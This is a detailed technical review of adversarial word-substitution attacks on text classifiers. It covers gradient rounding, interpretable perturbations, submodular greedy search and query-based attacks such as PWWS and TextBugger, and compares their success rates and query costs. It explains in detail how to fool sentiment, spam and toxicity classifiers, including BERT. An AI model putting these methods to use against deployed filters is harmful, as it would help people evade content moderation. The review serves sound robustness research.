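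The sudden collapse that the toy example predicts also occurs in these tests. On a convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 94.3%, rounded FGVM left the text nearly intact, with a BLEU of 89.0, but lowered accuracy only to 93.4%. When Xu and colleagues increased the perturbation enough to make the attack moderately effective, bringing accuracy down to 82.6%, BLEU fell to 20.6.

Xu and colleagues conclude that mapping perturbed vectors directly to words is "not applicable in NLP". This is a little too broad, because they also tested an attack by Tsai and colleagues that finds replacements by rounding but substitutes them one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words. It scored a BLEU of 48.3 while lowering accuracy to 83.8%, compared with 7.6 for FGVM at almost the same accuracy. A lot of the damage to the text therefore comes from replacing all the words at once instead of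 only the ones that matter. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) likewise attributes the "word-salad outputs" of rounding to treating all words as equally vulnerable. Still, 48.3 is far below HotFlip's score, so choosing the positions well doesn't prevent all of the damage.

It is unclear why Xu and colleagues found so much more disruption than Li and colleagues, who reported higher success rates after changing about a tenth of the words. The Yelp classifiers had far more training data and were more accurate, so fooling them may have required longer steps. Xu and colleagues also calculated BLEU only for texts that fooled the classifier, and those may be the most heavily altered.

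### Steering perturbations towards real words

*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) introduced iAdvT-Text, a method that builds each perturbation from directions toward existing words so that it is easier to turn back into words. Like Miyato and colleagues, Sato and colleagues used the perturbations to train classifiers, but their main aim was to let people read the perturbations as word substitutions.

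For a word with vector e and another word k with vector e_k, the direction vector is

d_k = (e_k − e) / ‖e_k − e‖

It always has length 1, however far away word k is. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r = Σ_k α_k · d_k

The method sets the weights in a single step from the gradient. If h_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to α_k, then α_k = ε · h_k / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ covers all the words of the text. By the chain rule, at the unperturbed text,

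h_k = g · d_k = g · (e_k − e) / ‖e_k − e‖

where g is the loss gradient at the word's vector. This is the first-order estimate that HotFlip uses, divided by the distance to the new word. HotFlip estimates the total rise in loss from a swap, while h_k is the rise per unit of distance.

| Replacement for "good" | First-order estimate | Distance | Rise per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
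| decent | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| poor | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0.99 |
| awful | 2.58 | 2.53 | 1.02 |
| table | 1.30 | 4.03 | 0.32 |

Dividing by the distance removes the advantage that distant words had. "Table" had almost six times the estimate of "fine", but now scores a third as much. "Awful" still ranks first, by a small margin.

Computing directions between all pairs of words would take too long, so Sato and colleagues used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word. They reason that distant words are mostly unrelated. In the toy example, a limit of two neighbours would keep "fine" and "decent" and exclude "awful" and "table". The limit is less reliable in real embedding spaces. In Miyato and colleagues' embeddings, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" before adversarial training.

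Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to make training less effective, because it leaves the perturbation at most ten directions instead of the 256 dimensions of the word vectors. On most datasets it didn't. These are the error rates of their LSTM classifiers on test data:

| Data | No perturbation | Unrestricted perturbation | Towards neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
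| Elec (electronics reviews) | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The last two columns differ by only ten of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, so the two methods are effectively tied there. The gains on the next three datasets are larger, and on DBpedia the restricted version was slightly worse than no perturbation. The restriction at least seems to do little harm when the method is used for training.

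Another result suggests that the benefit doesn't come from imitating word substitutions. When Sato and colleagues used only the single best direction for each word, the error rate on IMDB was 6.64%, hardly better than the 6.74% from random perturbations. Moving towards one word is the closest thing to a real substitution, but it helped much less than a mixture of directions. The mixture, like an FGSM step, doesn't correspond to a word. With "fine" and "decent" as the neighbours, the toy perturbation points along (−0.93, −0.32), which leads to neither. A weight can also be negative, which moves the vector away from that word.

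To produce an actual text, Sato and colleagues replace the original word with the one that has the largest weight. This works even if the step is tiny, whereas nearest-neighbour rounding needs a step long enough to leave the original word's region. The attacker can also rank positions by weight, since a small movement would raise the loss most where the weights are largest.

In one convincing example, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the prediction for a scathing review from negative to positive, though no reader would take the review as praise. In another, changing "the essence of this film" to "the essence from THIS film" also flipped the label, but the new phrase is ungrammatical.

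For comparison, Sato and colleagues matched the unrestricted perturbations to the words whose directions were most similar. One of the best matches replaced the marker at the end of a review with "Analyze". In the same review, their own method pointed from "better" to "worse", which is easy to understand. They acknowledge that replacing "better" with "worse" might change the correct label, so a readable perturbation can still fail as an attack.

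Sato and colleagues show a few example texts but report no success rate, so it is unclear how often the method produces a working attack. There is good reason to expect many failures, because choosing the word by its direction avoids the rounding problem but, like HotFlip, relies on an estimate that is inaccurate when the new word's vector is far from the original's.

*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) made the perturbations more like word substitutions. Its method, sparse projected gradient descent, avoids mixing directions by projecting each word's perturbation onto the direction of the nearby word that matches it best. It also discards perturbations below a certain size, so that only a few words change and unimportant ones are not changed needlessly. However, the nearby word can still mean the opposite of the original, and a vector that points towards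 a word must still be moved to that word's vector. Later attacks project onto real words repeatedly during the optimisation, which lets the attacker correct for a bad projection before the next step.

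## 2018 and 2019: choosing positions by gradient and words by exact test

The attack in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from real words, whereas the rounding attacks move word vectors first and look for real words afterwards. It lists a few paraphrases for each word of the text and searches for a good combination. It uses the gradient only to pick the positions to edit. To choose the words, it runs the classifier on the edited texts and keeps the one that scores best.

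### The attack as a choice of at most m replacements

Suppose a text x has n words, each with up to k − 1 permitted replacements. A list l of n whole numbers describes an attack: an entry of 0 leaves the word alone, and an entry of 3 puts in its third candidate. If T_l(x) is the edited text, V the embedding layer and C_y the probability of the wrong label y that the attacker wants, the problem is

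l* = argmax C_y(V(T_l(x))), over all l with at most m non-zero entries

There are far too many combinations to try them all. A 100-word text with 15 candidates per word has about 2 × 10⁴⁴ versions that differ from the original in exactly 20 places.

Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up exactly to a target.

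An invented classifier shows how making the best single swap at each step can miss the best attack. Each word has one replacement, which adds 4, 7, 9 or 12 to a total, and the wrong label's score rises as the total gets closer to 20. An attacker who always makes the best single swap starts with 12, adds 7 or 9 to reach 19 or 21, and stops there because any further swap lowers the score. The best attack leaves out the 12 and uses 4, 7 and 9, which add up to 20.

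The NP-hardness result holds even for some convex functions, because the attacker needs to maximise the function, and convex functions are only easy to minimise. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some classifiers are easy to attack optimally. In logistic regression, each replacement changes the weighted sum by a fixed amount, so the attacker can simply take the m replacements that change it most. Any text that flips the label is also enough for an attacker, even if it isn't the best possible one.

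### What the first-order version simplifies

The first-order estimate treats every classifier as if it were this easy. Let g_i be the gradient of C_y at the i-th word vector. For an edited text,

C_y(new) ≈ C_y(x) + Σ_i g_i · (e_i,new − e_i,old)

Each term of the sum depends on only one position, so the attacker can find the best candidate for each position separately. The estimated gain from the best candidate at position i is w_i, which is set to zero if no candidate helps. The estimated value of editing a set S of positions is the original probability plus the sum of w_i over S, so the best set is the m positions with the largest w_i. For the 100-word text, this takes 1,500 dot products and a sort instead of 10⁴⁴ trials.

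The simplification assumes that replacements don't affect each other. HotFlip's beam search partly corrects for this by computing a new gradient after each swap, but here all m choices use the same gradient. Lei and colleagues argue that the approximation is also poor for single words, since ReLUs break the smoothness it assumes and even synonyms can have vectors that are far apart. They blame this for the low success rates of earlier gradient attacks.

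### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Lei and colleagues therefore propose a weaker assumption than additivity. Let f(S) be the highest target probability the attacker can reach by editing only positions in S. It can never fall when S grows, because the attacker can always leave the extra positions alone. The function f is submodular if adding a position to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For every X ⊆ Y and every position i outside Y,

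f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y)

Submodularity is a form of diminishing returns, and max-pooling can produce it. Suppose a network scores the target class by adding the outputs of two filters, and each filter outputs its highest window score. Three possible word swaps, A, B and C, lie in different windows.

| Swaps made | First filter | Second filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
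| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A and B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| B and C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Swap A adds 2 to the score on its own but only 0.5 after B, because B has already raised the first filter's output. A greedy attacker with a budget of two swaps takes B, the best single swap, then either A or C, and reaches a score of 5. The best pair, A and C, reaches 5.5, so greedy search gains 3 of a possible 3.5 points, or 86%.

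For submodular functions that never fall as swaps are added, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Lei and colleagues take this from a 1978 result by Nemhauser and others. At any stage, making all m swaps of the best set would close the remaining gap to the best score. With diminishing returns, one of those swaps must close at least 1/m of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is never more than 1/e. With two swaps, greedy search reaches at least 75% of the best possible gain.

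The guarantee covers how much greedy search raises the target score, not how often it succeeds. If the best attack would raise the score by 10 and greedy search raises it by 6.3, greedy search fails on any text where flipping the label requires a rise of 8.

### How restrictive the conditions are

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified classifiers. One is a version of Kim's convolutional network without dropout or softmax. The proof requires that its windows don't overlap, that its output weights for the target class are zero or positive, and that each candidate word contributes at least as much to every filter as the word it replaces.

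Most real attacks don't meet these conditions. Kim's windows overlap, and hardly any synonym will raise or preserve a word's contribution to all 300 filters. If each contribution were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance that none would fall would be about one in 10⁹⁰.

The conditions on signs matter because lowering a filter's output can have increasing returns, as in the earlier example of a filter with two nearly equal windows. An attacker who wants a positive review to look negative will often need to lower the output of filters that detect praise, a case the theorem does not cover.

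Even under its stated conditions, the theorem appears to hold only when each window contains just one replaceable word. Suppose a filter's best window scores 3, another window, two words long, scores 1, and swapping either of those two words adds 1.5. The first swap raises the second window's score to 2.5 and leaves the output at 3. The second swap raises both the window's score and the output to 4. The second swap therefore gains more than the first, even though the windows don't overlap and neither swap lowers any score. The theorem's formula multiplies a whole filter by the vector of a single word, which makes sense only if the window is one word long or the attacker replaces the whole window as a unit.

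The other classifier is a recurrent network whose state is a single number:

h_t = φ(w · h_{t−1} + m · v_{t−1} + b)

Here v_{t−1} is a word vector, m is a list of weights, and the output is the last state multiplied by a constant. The constant and w must be positive, and the activation function φ must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning it never gets steeper as its input grows. Lei and colleagues call the result "quite surprising" because the words affect the output at different steps and their effects are not separable.

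None of the usual activation functions is concave everywhere. A ReLU gets steeper at zero, and tanh and the sigmoid function get steeper until their input reaches zero. In a two-word network with h_t = tanh(0.5 · h_{t−1} + x_t), one swap can therefore add either less or more to the final state after another swap. If both inputs start at 0, a swap that raises the first input to 1 adds 0.36 on its own, but only 0.12 after another swap has raised the second input to 1. If the second input instead starts at −2 and its swap raises it to −1, the first word's swap adds 0.04 on its own and 0.21 after the second word's swap. An attack usually starts in this negative range, because the classifier is confident of the other label.

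Softmax causes the same problem. In a two-class logistic regression that gives the target label a probability of 0.10, two swaps that each raise the weighted sum by 1.1 increase the probability to 0.25 and then to 0.50. The second swap adds more than the first, so the probability no longer shows diminishing returns. Greedy search would choose the same words with or without softmax, since a higher sum always means a higher probability.

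In the version sent to anonymous reviewers, the abstract of *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* claims submodularity for "some popular neural network text classifiers". The revised abstract adds the qualification "under simplifying assumption". The proofs suggest why greedy search might work well, but they don't show that it does for any classifier in ordinary use.

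### The gradient-guided search

Ordinary greedy search by exact score, which Kuleshov and colleagues used in 2018, tests every candidate at every position and then makes a single swap. Lei and colleagues wanted to avoid most of these tests. Their word-level algorithm works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the target probability at each word's vector, and take its length, p_i = ‖∇_i C_y‖.
2. Select the five positions with the longest gradients.
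3. Build every text that has either the original word or one of its candidates in each of these five positions.
4. Run the classifier on all these texts and keep the one with the highest target probability.
5. Repeat until the target probability reaches a set threshold or the attack has used up its budget of words, which is 20% of the text in the main experiments.

Lei and colleagues find candidate paraphrases for each word using Paragram-SL999, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors. They keep at most 15 candidates per word and drop any whose vector is too far from the original word's. They also drop a candidate if swapping it in changes the text's log-probability under a language model by more than a set amount. They check each candidate alone in the otherwise unchanged text, so two substitutions that each pass may still read badly together.

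The main danger of the first-order estimate is that it can favor a swap that doesn't actually help the attack, and the exact test in step 4 keeps such swaps out of the text. The original text is also among the options, so no step can make the attack worse if the classifier is deterministic.

The ranking in step 1 is cruder. Lei and colleagues base it on the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation, which updates the variable with the largest derivative and provably beats choosing a variable at random. A continuous variable can then move in the direction the derivative indicates, but a word can only be replaced by one of its candidates. In the earlier toy example, the gradient at "good" is long, but "decent" lies almost at right angles to it and gains only 0.04. A position with a long gradient can therefore take one of the five places even if it has no useful synonym. Ranking the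 positions by w_i, the estimated gain from the best candidate, would have avoided much of this and required only some dot products.

As printed, the algorithm can also get stuck. If no combination at the five positions helps, the text and therefore the gradient stay the same, so the next round picks the same five positions. A working program presumably avoids this.

Testing several replacements together can, in principle, find gains that single swaps miss. With the two-word window from the counterexample above, single-swap greedy search finds no gain from either word and changes neither, while a joint test finds the gain of 1. But the attack must first select both positions by gradient, and max-pooling makes that unlikely here. The filter's gradient goes only to the window that scores 3, so the two words get a gradient only if other filters have selected them.

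### A million combinations in a twentieth of a second

With 15 candidates and the original word at each of five positions, step 3 produces 16⁵ (1,048,576) texts. Exact greedy search on a 100-word text needs about 1,500 classifier runs per swap, or 7,500 for five swaps. The algorithm as printed should therefore need about 140 times as many runs as the greedy search it is meant to speed up. Yet Lei and colleagues report that it took about a quarter of the time, and 0.05 seconds on Yelp reviews.

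There are two likely explanations. First, the filters may leave far fewer than 15 candidates per position. With two per position, the combined search would test 3⁵ = 243 texts, compared with 1,000 for five steps of exact greedy search, which would match the reported speed fairly well. Second, the program may not try all the combinations. Lei and colleagues described the step as a "greedy search over the replacements" for the selected words in a talk at the SysML conference in April 2019. If this means choosing the word for one position at a time, five positions need at most 75 tests.

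The choice between these explanations affects the method's strength as well as its running time. A program that settles one position at a time would miss many of the joint effects that are supposed to make the method stronger than ordinary greedy search.

### How the three searches compare

Lei and colleagues compared the methods on a word-level convolutional network, allowing each attack to change at most 20% of the words. The tasks were detecting fake news (News), filtering spam (Trec07p) and classifying Yelp reviews. The table gives attack success rates and times in seconds.

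| Data | Gradient only | Time | Greedy by exact score | Time | Gradient-guided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 0.21 | 28.4% | 1.46 | 45.4% | 0.31 |
| Trec07p | 3.4% | 0.05 | 24.9% | 0.33 | 45.3% | 0.09 |
| Yelp | 9.1% | 0.03 | 45.0% | 0.21 | 55.9% | 0.05 |

Using the gradient alone worked badly. Exact greedy search succeeded two to seven times as often, though it took about seven times as long. It is not entirely clear what the gradient baseline was, because Lei and colleagues describe the earlier gradient method both as choosing synonyms by the first-order estimate and as replacing a word with the nearest neighbour in the gradient's direction. In both versions, the attacker chooses a replacement without first testing it on the classifier.

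The gradient-guided search took at most 1.8 times as long as the gradient-only attack and succeeded 3.5 to 13 times as often. This is good evidence that the gradient is more useful for choosing which positions to edit than for choosing the replacement words. It is not conclusive, because the experiment did not include a version that picks five positions at random and then tests their candidates exactly, which would show how much the gradient ranking contributes.

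The gradient-guided search also beat exact greedy search, which is more surprising. Exact greedy search examines every position, so on a fixed classifier its first swap is at least as good as any other single swap. The gradient-guided search can do better only by finding better combinations of swaps, or because greedy search makes early choices that turn out badly later. Such effects exist, but the jump from 24.9% to 45.3% on spam is a lot for them to explain.

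Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's values to zero, probably accounts for part of the difference. Programmers normally use it only in training, but Lei and colleagues left it on, at 5%, during the attack. The classifier therefore gave the same text a slightly different score on each run.

This randomness hurts an attacker who makes one small change at a time. Suppose dropout adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 to each reading of the target probability. Among 1,500 candidate swaps that have no effect, the highest reading would be about 0.17 too high. A swap that truly raises the probability by 0.01 is then almost impossible to pick out, and greedy search will mostly choose words whose readings happened to be high. A set of five swaps that together raise the probability by 0.2 is much easier to recognise. The five-word method also makes fewer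 noisy choices, because it can change 20 words in four rounds, while exact greedy search needs 20 rounds.

The size of the noise in this example is invented, and 5% dropout may shift the scores by less, but the effect clearly favours the gradient-guided search. With dropout off, as in an ordinary deployed classifier, exact greedy search would probably close some of the gap. The comparison with the gradient-only attack is more reliable, because exact greedy search beat the gradient alone on all three tasks even though it relies on small differences between noisy scores.

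### Adding sentence paraphrases

The full attack first paraphrases sentences, then runs the word-level search on the result. A pretrained model generates paraphrases for each sentence, and the attacker greedily picks the ones that raise the target probability most, changing up to 20% of the sentences. Lei and colleagues compared the full attack with exact greedy search, which they allowed to replace up to 50% of the words.

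| Data | Full attack: accuracy | Full attack: success rate (calculated) | Greedy: accuracy | Greedy: success rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 35.4% | 62% | 71.0% | 24% |
| Trec07p | 48.6% | 51% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Yelp | 23.1% | 75% | 39.0% | 58% |

Without an attack, the network correctly labelled 93.1% of the News texts, 99.1% of the emails and 93.6% of the Yelp reviews. The success rates follow from these figures if the attacks skipped texts the network had already mislabelled. The full attack's rates are 6 to 19 points above the word-only rates, so most of the damage comes from replacing single words. Oddly, the greedy attack's success rate on News is 24%, lower than the 28.4% in the word-only comparison, although the attacker could now change more than twice as many words. The two experiments must have differed in some other way, or dropout made the results erratic.

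Some of the attacked texts are convincing. In a long, enthusiastic review of a dog groomer, the attack changed one sentence about prices to "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below". This switched an LSTM's prediction from positive to negative, with complete confidence both times. Other edits are less successful. In an email recommending a programming book by John M. Chambers, the attack changed "consult" to "contact", so the email now seems to suggest writing to the author. It also changed "implementation details" to "implementing details".

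Five people judged 60 texts for each task. Their accuracy was the same on the original and attacked texts for spam (80%) and Yelp (100%). On News it fell from 70% to 50%, which is chance level for two classes, so the edits may have removed something readers rely on. All six accuracy figures are multiples of ten, which suggests each may be based on far fewer than 60 judgements.

The judges also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a human wrote each text. The attacked texts scored about the same as the originals, but the original Yelp reviews scored only 1.93, below the 2.10 for the attacked versions. Because real reviews scored so low, these ratings are weak evidence of whether readers would notice the edits.

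Adversarial training helped modestly. After Lei and colleagues retrained the network with attacked texts, its accuracy under attack rose from 35.4% to 40.0% on News, from 48.6% to 54.2% on Trec07p and from 23.1% to 44.4% on Yelp. Accuracy on the original texts also rose on all three tasks, by at most 1.3 points.

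## How gradient attacks compare with attacks that only query the classifier

The search by Lei and colleagues did much better than the gradient alone because it tested its swaps on the classifier. An attacker without the parameters can run the same test, since it requires only the class probabilities for an edited text. From 2018, several researchers built attacks that used only these tests. On the same LSTM and convolutional classifiers, these black-box scoring attacks have mostly beaten the gradient attacks their designers chose for comparison, despite having less access to the classifier.

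### Ranking words by deleting or masking them

An attacker without gradients can measure a word's importance directly by deleting it, or replacing it with the unknown-word token, and seeing how far the probability of the current class falls. Samanta and Mehta had only estimated this fall, using a gradient. Starting with the most important word, the attacker then submits the text once with each candidate replacement and keeps the one that lowers the probability most.

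Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compare the main variants:

- Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) used exact greedy search, which tests every candidate at every position instead of ranking the words.
- DeepWordBug (2018) ranks words by scores such as the change in the prediction when the unknown-word marker replaces a word. It then misspells the top-ranked words.
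- TextFooler (2019) ranks words by deletion and replaces them with synonyms. It rejects edits that a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, rates as too different in meaning.
- PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. It finds the most damaging synonym for every word, then orders the swaps by their measured effect, weighted by the effect of masking the word.

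### What the queries cost

Suppose a 71-word review, the average length in the 2016 experiment, needs nine changes and each word has 50 candidate replacements. A deletion-based attack submits the original, 71 versions that each omit one word, and 50 versions for each of the nine changes, which makes 1 + 71 + 450 = 522 queries. HotFlip's greedy version computes a new gradient for each swap and checks the label at the end, so it needs about ten forward and ten backward passes.

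| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every candidate at every position, nine times | 30,151 | 0 |
| PWWS | 3,631 | 0 |
| Deletion ranking, then exact tests | 522 | 0 |
| Gradient ranking, then exact tests | 451 | 1 |
| HotFlip, greedy | about 10 | about 10 |

If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, HotFlip's total equals about 30 queries, a seventeenth of the deletion-based attack's 522. This ratio depends heavily on the number of candidates per word. With five, the deletion-based attack needs 117 queries, about four times HotFlip's total. With a whole vocabulary of 10,000 words, it needs about 90,000, or 3,000 times HotFlip's total. HotFlip needs the same number of passes in all three cases, plus some dot products.

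A gradient's main advantage is that it can screen a whole vocabulary at once. This matters less when the attacker has to preserve the meaning, because only a few dozen synonyms may be left for each word. The attacker can then test them all instead of relying on a gradient estimate that is often wrong, which might explain how an attacker could do well without gradients. If this explanation is right, choosing by gradient should do worse than exact tests when both use the same short list of synonyms, and it should do relatively better as the list grows.

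### Choosing from the same synonyms

Ren and colleagues came closest to testing the first prediction. All their attacks drew synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The gradient baseline picked the synonym with the largest first-order estimate. Two other baselines picked each synonym by running the classifier on the candidates. One went through the text in order, and the other started with the words whose masking changed the classifier's output most. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG) and question topics (Yahoo).

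| Data and classifier | No attack | Random synonyms | Gradient | Exact tests, text order | Exact tests, masking order | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 86.55% | 45.36% | 37.43% | 10.00% | 9.64% | 5.50% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 84.86% | 37.79% | 14.57% | 3.57% | 3.93% | 2.00% |
| AG, character CNN | 89.70% | 67.80% | 72.14% | 58.50% | 62.45% | 56.30% |
| AG, CNN | 90.56% | 74.13% | 73.63% | 60.70% | 59.70% | 56.72% |
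| Yahoo, LSTM | 92.00% | 74.50% | 73.80% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 53.00% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 96.01% | 82.09% | 80.10% | 69.15% | 66.67% | 57.71% |

Exact tests in text order left accuracy 11 to 27 points lower than the gradient did. Ren and colleagues don't say in which order the gradient baseline visits the words, but the order is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because switching the exact tests from text order to masking order never changed accuracy by more than four points.

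On the word-level topic classifiers, choosing synonyms by gradient was at most two points better than choosing them at random, and on the character-level network it was worse. In a character-level network, a synonym changes several characters at once and, if its length differs, shifts every character after it, so a first-order estimate probably predicts the true effect poorly. The gradient did help on film reviews, especially against the BiLSTM. Max-pooling might explain why it helped less against the convolutional network, but architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient also helped very little against the LSTM on Yahoo questions.

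The random baseline did a lot of damage for an attack that chooses replacements without information about the classifier. It keeps replacing words until the label changes, and WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including ones that don't fit the sentence. In one example, both the random and the gradient attack turned "a small love story" into "a belittled honey taradiddle". Some of the measured damage therefore comes from text that is close to nonsense.

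### Masking a word or replacing it

Yang and colleagues compared attacks by the number of words each had to change. They attacked a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews, editing one word at a time until the predicted label changed. Their Greedy Attack ranks words by masking them, then tests every candidate at the chosen positions. Saliency-FGSM ranks words by the size of their gradients and picks replacements with the sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues. Five people judged the sentiment of each text, and a text counted as correct only if a majority gave it the true label.

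| Attack | Ranking | Edit | Words changed | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0 | 89.0% |
| Greedy Attack | Masking | Replacement chosen by exact test | 2.12 | 84.4% |
| Saliency-FGSM | Gradient size | Replacement chosen by sign matching | 9.20 | 80.7% |
| Delete-1 | Masking | Word masked | 18.16 | 77.1% |
| DeepWordBug | Scores based on the words before and after | Word misspelt | 25.82 | 81.6% |

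Greedy Attack and Delete-1 rank words similarly, so the difference between 2 and 18 changed words must come mainly from what they replace those words with. Masking "excellent" removes evidence for a positive label, while a well-chosen replacement also adds evidence against it. The gradient attack did better than masking but needed more than four times as many changes as the exact tests.

Sign matching ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so this comparison doesn't test gradients at their best. HotFlip's score would probably have found better words. But sign matching could choose from the whole dictionary, while Greedy Attack was limited to words whose vectors were close to the original word's. In the 2018 version of the paper, every method chose from the 500 most frequent words, and Greedy Attack again fooled both the convolutional network and an LSTM more often than the other methods did.

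Yang and colleagues also trained a pair of networks to attack texts without querying the classifier. One network picks which words to replace, and the other picks replacements from the 500 most frequent words. Training the main version of this Gumbel Attack requires white-box access because it uses the classifier's gradients. The attack was the fastest they tested, even counting training time. But changing two words per review lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 25 points, compared with 75 for Greedy Attack. Against the LSTM on Yahoo questions, Gumbel Attack fooled the classifier less often than Saliency-FGSM, which was therefore not always the weakest attack.

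### How much the ranking matters

An attack can also use the gradient to rank positions and exact tests to choose the words, as Lei and colleagues did. To isolate the effect of the ranking, Yoo and colleagues kept the candidates and the way replacements are chosen fixed, and changed only the order in which the attack visits the words. The gradient ranking orders words by the length of the gradient at each one, and a control visits them in random order. They attacked both BERT and an LSTM, but the figures below are for BERT and may not carry over to recurrent and convolutional classifiers.

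The attacks took candidate words from three sources: neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to push antonyms apart, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by shared units of meaning. Automatic checks on similarity and part of speech removed unsuitable edits. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries.

| Search | Yelp, embedding | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | Film sentences, embedding | Film sentences, HowNet | Film sentences, WordNet |
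|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) | 19.8% (14) | 56.6% (46) | 53.4% (24) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) |
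| Every candidate at every position | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |

The gradient ranking was at most 8 points better than random order, and with WordNet synonyms it made no difference. It was within 3 points of the deletion ranking in every case except Yelp with HowNet, where it was 14 points worse. It used far fewer queries than the deletion ranking, about 130 to 175 fewer on the long Yelp reviews, because it doesn't have to delete each word in turn.

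However, success rates understate the value of trying words in a good order. These attacks can try every word, so a poor order mostly adds unnecessary replacements before the label changes. On IMDB with a convolutional network, Ren and colleagues' exact tests replaced 15.1% of the words in text order, 14.4% in masking order and 3.8% in the order used by PWWS. For a review of average length, that is 49, 47 and 12 words. Failed attacks may explain part of the gap if the averages include them, since they replace many words without changing the label.

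PWWS probably saves so many edits because it knows what each swap does before it makes any of them. It scores a swap at position i as

H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i

where S_i is the fall in probability from masking the word and ΔP_i the fall from its best synonym. The softmax flattens the differences between the masking scores. A word with S = 0.3 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with S = 0, so the order depends mostly on ΔP, and important words without a useful synonym come late. The attacker pays for this order with tests at every position, which is why PWWS needs 3,631 queries in the 71-word example.

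### Separating the candidates from the search

Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers who propose a new search often also change the permitted edits, which makes it impossible to tell which change improved the results. In their own experiments with deletion ranking on Yelp, switching the permitted substitutes from embedding neighbours to HowNet raised the success rate from 33.7% to 91.9%. Changing the ranking never had nearly as large an effect.

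The search method also matters, though less. Testing every candidate at every position beat deletion ranking by 1 to 9 points in five of the six cases and by 25 in the other. Beam search with a width of eight added another 1 to 6 points but took three to seven times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend word rankings for long texts or tight time limits, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise. Particle swarm optimisation evolves a population of edited texts, and it used an average of 62,346 queries per Yelp review with HowNet.

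TextBugger combines all three changes, which makes its success rates hard to interpret. Li and colleagues' white-box version ranks words by their gradients, then tries five kinds of edit on each word and keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability most. On IMDB it fooled a convolutional network on 90.5% of reviews and an LSTM on 86.7%, while the attacks that round a perturbed vector to the nearest word stayed below 37%. On a set of toxic comments, it reached 82.5% and 94.8% respectively, while the rounding attacks stayed below 31%.

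Four of TextBugger's five edits misspell a word or add a space to it, which can make the word unknown to a word-level classifier. The fifth replaces the word with a near neighbour. TextBugger differs from the rounding attacks in its choice of positions, its candidates and its use of exact tests, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

The black-box version ranks sentences, then ranks the words within them by deletion. It fooled ten sentiment services and models on 66% to 100% of IMDB reviews. Li and colleagues did not run it on the convolutional network and LSTM from the white-box test, so the results don't show whether gradients or deletions rank words better.

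### How well the explanation fits

Ren and colleagues' results support the first prediction, as do those of Lei and colleagues, whose exact greedy search beat the gradient alone. Strict rules can also leave few candidates. In Yoo and colleagues' tests with embedding neighbours, the search that tests every candidate at every position averaged only 35 queries per film sentence. Its first round tests every permitted swap, so a typical sentence can't have had more than about 35 of them, which leaves a gradient very little to screen. The same may be true of HotFlip's word-level test, which had 41 successes under strict rules.

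There is less evidence for the second prediction. Xu and colleagues included TextFooler in a later round of their comparison, and they mention no similarity threshold in their description of HotFlip. Changing a single word with HotFlip lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on short Yelp reviews from 94.3% to 81.5%. TextFooler lowered it to 87.7%, with about the same overlap with the original text. This fits the idea that a gradient is most useful when any word is allowed, although the two attacks differ in other ways.

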